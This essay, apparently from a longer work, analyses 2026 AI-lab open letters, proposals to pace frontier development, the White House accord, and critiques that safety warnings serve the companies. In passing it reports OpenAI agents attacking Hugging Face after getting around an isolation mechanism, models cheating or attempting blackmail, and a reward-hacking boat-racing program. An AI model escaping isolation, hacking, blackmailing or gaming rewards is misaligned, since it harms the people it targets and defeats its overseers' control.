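The joint letters of 2026 covered military use of AI as well as catastrophic risk. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use AI. The companies could have agreed to this request immediately, without legislation. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

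In June a joint letter to Congress addressed biological weapons and DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. Amodei had already argued in January for requiring suppliers to screen orders for pathogens. Such a law would bind the companies that make DNA and cost AI labs almost nothing, so lab heads can easily support it. It would also be useful, because screening works whichever AI model a customer has used, including a downloaded one with no safeguards.

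The same month, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors) that discussed a pause as an option. No other lab signed it. In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", so discussing a pause was a change for Anthropic.

### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed the next statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and wrote that its impact and support made him more hopeful about humanity's survival. He counted 1,224 signatures on 29 July, and by early August Willison (2026) reported 1,324.

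The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

The letter's signers wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary. Like the extinction statement of 2023, the letter could therefore attract people with very different views. Some coverage made it sound like a demand to slow down at once. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* described it as a call for the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was more accurate.

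Amodei signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the French company Mistral among the signers' employers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, but Altman did not sign. In an interview published the same day, he said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. He also said on a podcast that the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

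The letter committed nobody to slowing down, but it carried weight because so many of its signers build the systems and were publicly asking for something that might delay their own work.

It came a few days after a very different letter about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign that one. According to Willison, the company replied that it had never advocated a ban on such models, but that people could misuse them for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Anthropic also wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from another developer's model.

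### Why no lab slows down alone

By the end of July, the labs were in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. Suppose two labs would each rather both go slowly than both race. For each lab, racing would win customers from a slower rival and avoid losing them to a faster one. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that they both go slowly.

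There are two usual ways out. Somebody can change the payoffs, for instance with a law that fines a lab for racing, or the labs can agree to slow down, which only works if they can check that everyone does. AI training happens inside private data centres, so a rival cannot tell from outside whether a company has slowed down or simply stopped announcing things.

The model is also slightly exaggerated, since a lab can exercise some caution without losing its place. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its own training at about the start of September.

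### What three rivals said on 12 September

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed a three-step plan that began with verification. First, independent evaluators would work inside each lab, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate, with government help, on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

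The only commitment was Anthropic's, and it covered only the evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work. Anthropic also published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators will also monitor these figures. If other labs reported the same figures, outsiders could start to tell which labs were slowing down.

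"I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote on X that day. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right," which Brewster (2026) used as his title.

Musk's statement did not commit him to anything. Altman went further and promised independent evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). He also said OpenAI might not go public in 2026, given the state of AI safety. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI grants the access and stays private, which makes these statements worth more than the agreement itself, but neither limits what OpenAI may train.

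In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump gathered the AI industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, which was holding its developer conference that day with Altman on stage. Microsoft was not among the six companies represented.

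Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes the four layers of control the CEOs endorsed. Companies should have internal controls that track dangerous abilities and can stop a model from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, an outside auditor should verify that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all three. Several of these practices were already in place at the companies that signed. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its model from the web, but the model got around it. The outside audit is therefore the most useful of the four layers, provided the auditor is free to report that a control has failed.

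Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, noted that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." None of its four layers required a slower pace, though Amodei, Altman and Musk had agreed seventeen days earlier that one was needed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg could sign it without giving up anything he had written in July. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he spoke at the White House about audits and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

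### A number for the speed limit

To slow down together, labs would have to agree on what they are slowing. On 22 November Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a measure and published OpenAI's figures for it going back to GPT-3.5.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. For each piece, the model assigns a probability *p* to what actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were guessing at random among ten options.

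Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to exceed a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The speed of development would therefore depend on progress in safety research, whereas a six-month pause would end on schedule regardless of progress.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, which labs rarely do. He wrote that the aim should be to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He thought loss was an excellent research tool, but that a limit based on it would have three drawbacks, which a complete system would have to make up for.

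The definition uses a model's loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward the model for doing things such as solving science problems and writing code. A lab could keep a model's loss just above the limit and still make the model far more capable in the second stage. Labs would also have to measure loss on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

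The proposal also relies on each lab to adopt the limits individually. This may raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement between rivals, but a lab that sets its own limit can drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

Anthropic's curve included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 凤凰网, the November model was a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. So the company's models kept improving after its chief executive called for a slower pace. He had said that progress would "still seem fast", and outsiders cannot tell how fast it would have been otherwise.

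### The cryptography statement

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, in tests by researchers at each company, unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government first, and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

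No other lab signed. The two companies asked everyone to follow the National Security Agency's advice and move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses.

The signers accepted more specific obligations in this text than in any of the year's other joint texts. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The public will find it hard to check most of this, because the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. That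 secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing these details now would help attackers.

The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She was writing about cryptography, where finding a flaw early gives defenders time to replace the broken method. Her point also counts against an AI slowdown that leaves out some capable developers, which is why Hassabis and Amodei both want a slowdown that eventually extends beyond the United States.

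## The objection that warnings serve the companies

The companies behind these statements sell the technology they describe as dangerous, so it is fair to ask how the warnings benefit them. Critics give three answers, often without distinguishing them. The capture argument is that frightened legislators write rules that large labs can afford to follow and small competitors can't. The promotion argument is that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. The distraction argument is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

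A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. Critics who worry about capture expect too much regulation, while those who worry about distraction usually expect too little. None of the arguments shows that the danger is imaginary, since a company can gain from a warning that is true.

### Rules that raise rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now closely associate him with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in that article. He argued that firms have more reason to organise than their customers do. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each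 customer a few dollars, so the firms hire lobbyists and the customers don't notice the cost.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example, which Lee retells in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers liked the bans because they removed legal competition for moonshine, but they couldn't give legislators that reason. Baptists wanted the same bans for religious reasons and could say so openly. Yandle wrote, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), that a carefully constructed rule can restrict competition while citizens believe it serves only the public.

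The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in June 2023, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and lab chiefs as the bootleggers. With AI, one person can play both roles. Amodei, for example, may sincerely fear an engineered pandemic and also stand to gain from a law about it.

Applied to the lab leaders, the capture argument has four premises:

1. Their warnings make legislators more willing to regulate frontier AI.
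2. The resulting rules cost small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones.
3. The extra cost keeps competitors out of the market.
4. The lab leaders know this, and it is part of why they warn.

Only the last premise is about motives. Whether a law would protect the big labs doesn't depend on whether its supporters are sincere. Most of the public argument has been about motives, although a legislator drafting a bill mainly needs to know about its costs and its effect on competitors.

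Some economists think Stigler overstated his case. According to an essay in ProMarket, industries do not usually acquire regulation, and it nearly always matters whether regulators believe their rules will do good. Industry could still influence regulation in the subtler way that Leach saw in the Senate hearings, where officials who hear mostly from the industry come to share its views.

### Clark's essay and the reply from Sacks

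The best-known version of the charge followed a talk by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes usually turn out to be a pile of clothes. With AI, he wrote, the light shows "true creatures", and some people are spending a lot of money to convince others that the creatures are only clothes.

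Clark's evidence was less dramatic than his imagery. He noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown more signs of recognising its own situation than earlier models, and that AI tools were already writing parts of the software that would help build their successors. He also recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program drove in circles and never finished the race, repeatedly hitting the same target and catching fire, because that scored more points. Clark thought getting a language model to be "helpful" was the same sort of problem.

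He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish economic data for people worried about jobs, monitoring results for those worried about children, and details of misbehaving models for those worried about control. He did not ask for a licensing agency. But he also wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis would surely come, and that people like him should have policy ideas ready. A suspicious reader could easily take that as a plan to use a crisis to push through more ambitious policies.

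David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

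Amodei gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups use Claude, so harming them would make no sense.

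The exemption is a good reply, but the point about customers is weaker. Start-ups that build apps on Claude are not the ones that would compete with it. If a law kept new model developers out, Anthropic's customers would have fewer suppliers and Anthropic might sell more.

Almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic while disclosing that his firm had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* turned the accusation of self-interest back on Sacks.

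### What a test costs a large and a small company

Suppose a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to pay for safety tests that cost $20 million a year, a figure invented for this example. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that pace.

| Annual revenue | Cost of tests if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts firms under $500 million |
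|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays nearly 700 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does. This effect can arise without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who found the same effect in rules that may do good overall. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective much better than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

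The exemption removes the smallest company's burden completely but doesn't help the middle company, which still pays over 100 times Anthropic's share. It would also give a firm with $499 million in revenue a reason to stop growing. A law could reduce these problems by phasing in the duties, or by charging developers in proportion to revenue and using the money to pay for everyone's tests.

But a $20 million test seems unlikely to keep anyone from competing at the frontier. Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover a company with little revenue only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and the tests would add at most 2 percent to that. Amodei argues that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. If he is right, most small companies could not build a frontier model even without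 any rules.

### The "DMV for AI"

The dispute resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks, who had left his White House role by then, again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The Japanese site TechFeed counted nine consecutive replies from him on X, one of which cited Stigler.

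Sacks argued that an AI agency would make models wait in line for approval while Chinese developers carried on. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei called that a false choice. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mobs do. He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller ones. It favoured stricter testing for the strongest models, and a limit on the pace of development would hold back the leaders while others caught up.

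This fairly describes how such a limit would affect challengers, but it leaves out a benefit to the leaders. Frontier labs spend enormous sums to stay ahead of one another. If they had to slow down together, each could spend less without losing its place. A shared limit could therefore raise the profits of the companies it restrains, which is one reason governments are wary when competitors agree to hold back.

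Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably cope with the rules more easily, but few people would want to do without food inspections. The example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring for an industry with only a handful of leading firms, where losing one or two would matter much more.

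Sacks's point about queues also deserves a better answer than it got, because delay can cost a young company more than the test itself. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would use up $30 million during a six-month wait for approval, with nothing to sell, while a rich competitor lives on the revenue from its existing models. An agency could reduce the problem by setting a deadline, after which a developer may release the model unless the agency has found a specific danger.

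Airlines offer the most useful precedent, because American regulators have treated them in two different ways. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. The Board controlled routes and fares, and could reject a new airline because it thought the market had enough. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei wants AI regulation to follow, certifies that aircraft are safe. An AI agency is much less likely to become like the Board if the law lets it refuse a model only for being dangerous.

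### Where capture is most plausible

The capture argument is more convincing for open-weights models. A law that required developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for Anthropic to obey, since it runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for a developer that gives its model away, whatever its size. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold would only partly solve this, because some open developers are large.

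Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has made this complaint for years. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture and lobbying against open AI research. In the August dispute, according to TechFeed, Baker said that almost every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter by Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open models. Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, also warned against letting a chief executive build a "protective moat" around his business in his opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon*, where he said he expected the next breakthroughs to come from small developers.

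Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks. Those risks are real, but a sincere safety rule is hardest to tell from a self-serving one when it covers open models. Anthropic's call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation deserves the same scrutiny, because a crackdown would directly protect the company's investment.

In September 2026, critics on the left and right shared the worry that the warnings serve the companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because big business had come up with the rules in the first place.

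The theory that warnings serve the companies risks becoming impossible to refute. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that this might still give the company what it wanted, because a rushed and opaque ban would make the industry long for a regular approval process. That may be true, but if a government ban on Anthropic's own products counts as evidence that the company is capturing its regulators, almost anything would. The rules that the companies lobbied for and against are more useful evidence.

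### Danger as advertising

A customer who hears the warning that a model can find flaws in every major operating system also learns that it is very good with software. Knowledge of pathogens similarly overlaps with knowledge of medicine. The journalist Brian Merchant wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that AI start-ups wanted people to be afraid of their products. The historian Lee Vinsel had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch but presents it as a cause for concern.

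Quartz raised this objection to Amodei's January 2026 essay. It granted that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Claude received a software update the same day. This is weak evidence, since AI companies update their products so often that the same coincidence would have occurred on many other days. Quartz argued more convincingly that the essay presented Anthropic as the only lab voicing its worries in public.

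A warning can be good advertising even if it is accurate, but the promotion argument is strongest if the labs exaggerate what their models can do. LeCun supported that premise in 2024, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." because language models were nowhere near human intelligence. The premise became harder to defend after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws.

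Huang made both the promotion argument and the regulatory capture argument. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. Huang has an interest of his own, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and Amodei wants to stop it from selling its best chips to China.

Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, observed that Amodei and Altman had both softened their messages about employment while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had once predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but by August he was describing it as a multiplier of what people produce. If frightening people helped companies raise money, the opposite would be expected. This is weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, but it suggests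 that executives do not think every frightening forecast helps them.

Baker's complaint also counts against the promotion argument. Worried about the industry's business, he blamed Amodei's gloom for turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Warnings can attract customers and provoke opposition at the same time, because the audiences differ. Calling a model dangerous may impress a bank choosing a coding tool and alarm a family living beside a planned data centre. Nobody has published a good estimate of which effect is larger.

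Anthropic and OpenAI also publish findings that few marketing departments would choose, such as reports of their models cheating or attempting blackmail. If a critic counts these reports as marketing too, because a blackmailing model sounds clever, then no disclosure could count against the theory that warnings serve the companies. The critic would also have to praise companies that kept quiet about their failures.

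The warnings probably promote the companies to some extent, whatever the speakers intend. That is a poor reason to ignore them, because outsiders can test whether a model has the abilities its maker describes. People who suspect hype have as much reason to want third-party testing as people who fear catastrophe.

### Attention to present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, has called talk of existential threats a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of risk. El Louadi (2025) argued at greater length in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that such talk draws policy attention to hypothetical systems, lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept today's harms as necessary to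 avoid an apocalypse.

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that AI had shown no sustained ability to improve itself and had plateaued whenever researchers tried. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs, which weakens that part of his case. His point about power still holds, because a few companies control most of the computing capacity whether or not their models ever escape human control.

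Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out as two premises. One says that existential-risk talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

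The other premise says that if these effects occur, the talk distracts people from the harm AI does today.

The philosophers found no evidence that worry about AI had caused investment in it. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they thought ChatGPT had probably caused both the investment and the worry. They accepted that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attributed this to money and power the executives had before anyone discussed AI and extinction. Tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their own products even while playing down the dangers.

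They found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians also kept legislating on present harms. That same year, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

They also rejected the second premise as stated, arguing that attention is not always fixed and that a rule aimed at one kind of harm may reduce another. They conceded that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but do almost nothing to prevent loss of control.

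The paper is careful, but some of its evidence is weak. One apology from Google cannot show how companies usually talk. California's veto is out of date as evidence, because the next year the state passed SB 53, which does concern catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper comes partly from an interested party.

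Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms in a 2025 *PNAS* study. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

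This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not make people worry less about other problems, at least in the short run. It does not show whether the same is true in a legislature, where time is limited and a staff member who spends a month drafting rules for pathogen tests cannot spend that month on hiring software. But the best-known case does not fit the theory well. At Altman's first Senate hearing, the senators spent much of their time on jobs, false information and other familiar harms, and he never mentioned extinction.

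### How much an interested warning is worth

The more often an executive would give the same warning if the danger were small, the less the warning should change a listener's opinion. A listener can consider this without knowing what the executive is thinking.

Suppose a listener initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that the risk from AI is high. Suppose also that a lab leader would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the risk were high and 60 percent of the time if it were low, since warnings also bring attention and influence. These numbers are illustrative. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, the risk is high in 100, and the leader gives a warning in 80 of them. The risk is low in the other 900, and the leader gives a warning in 540 of them. The leader therefore gives a warning in 620 worlds, and the risk is high in 80 of those, so hearing a warning raises the listener's estimate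 of the chance of a high risk from 10 to about 13 percent.

A costly signal is an act that people would lose too much by taking if they did not believe what it conveys. Giving up a profitable product for a year might be one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and that a leader would give up the product 40 percent of the time if it were high but only 5 percent of the time if it were low. In 1,000 such cases, leaders would give up the product in 40 where the risk was high and 45 where it was low. Seeing a leader do this would therefore raise the chance that the risk is high from 10 percent to 47 percent.

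The general rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the risk is high ÷ chance of it if the risk is low).

The warning multiplies the odds by 1.33 and the costly act by 8. The costly act is less likely than the warning in either case, but it is stronger evidence because so few people would do it without a reason. If the leader does not act, the listener's estimate should fall slightly, from 10 percent to about 7.

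A long list of signatures can mislead. By the same arithmetic, ten independent warnings, each as informative as the one above, would raise the 10 percent to about 66 percent. But ten lab leaders who compete for the same investors and read the same research are not independent sources, so their joint statement may be little more informative than a single warning.

According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks asked in September 2026 why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. He was in effect asking them to show that they meant their warnings by giving something up. The labs can answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which is a good reason to want a law. But calling for a law requires little sacrifice from them until one is likely to pass.

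OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. This is weak evidence that its executives feared extinction, because any company with good lawyers might have done the same after such an incident. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, is better evidence of sincerity, because he gave up a senior post and had no product to promote. It shows that he believed what he said, though he could still be wrong.

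Reassurances from people with a financial stake in AI deserve the same skepticism. Huang would probably call AI safe whether or not it was, because Nvidia sells more chips if governments leave the industry alone. An investor in start-ups has similar reasons to call a safety rule regulatory capture.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan proposed a way to make policy without deciding who is sincere. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published on 10 November 2026, they took a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but did not assume this would lead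 to superintelligence. They also saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks.

This programme is more active than the one Narayanan and Kapoor set out earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. In November the three authors urged institutional reform and called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital that detects outbreaks early, or a power company that repairs its software quickly, is safer whether Amodei is right about the danger or only promoting Claude. But governments cannot prepare for everything, and much of the evidence about which threats are closest is still inside the labs.

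## The objection that leaders keep building what they warn about

Sacks doubted that the lab leaders meant their warnings. Other critics take the warnings seriously and think that makes the leaders' conduct worse, because someone who believes a product might kill everyone should not be building it. In autumn 2026 these critics included people who had just left the labs and a scientist whose research the labs depend on.

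### The charge from inside the labs

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers worked under, but did not call it fake.

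Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. But he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and said he was leaving the industry. Giving up that money is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

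He also explained why people who believe AI could kill everyone keep building it. In posts quoted in The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He hoped the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more likely, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

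Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. This time, senior colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

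Hubinger's number is not unusual in the field. Fortune (2026) compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger was also talking about future systems, and considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

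His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

David Robinson's complaint was more about how OpenAI works. He resigned after three and a half years at the company, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI operates by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety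 and security practices.

Altman defends the same trial and error as a way to find faults while they are small. He and Robinson agree that it produces failures but disagree about whether those failures will stay small enough to learn from.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, he admitted that he had spent years believing whatever let him keep doing the work he loved. He granted that staff have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and he rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must win it. In his view, no company and neither country in the race was ready to safely build the AI they were pursuing. Bengio has some interest in the outcome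 because he runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, which would like to hire the people who leave.

Two weeks earlier, Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then say they are locked in a race. Altman had told the Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio replied in his October letter that the heads of the big labs were not acting as if they believed this.

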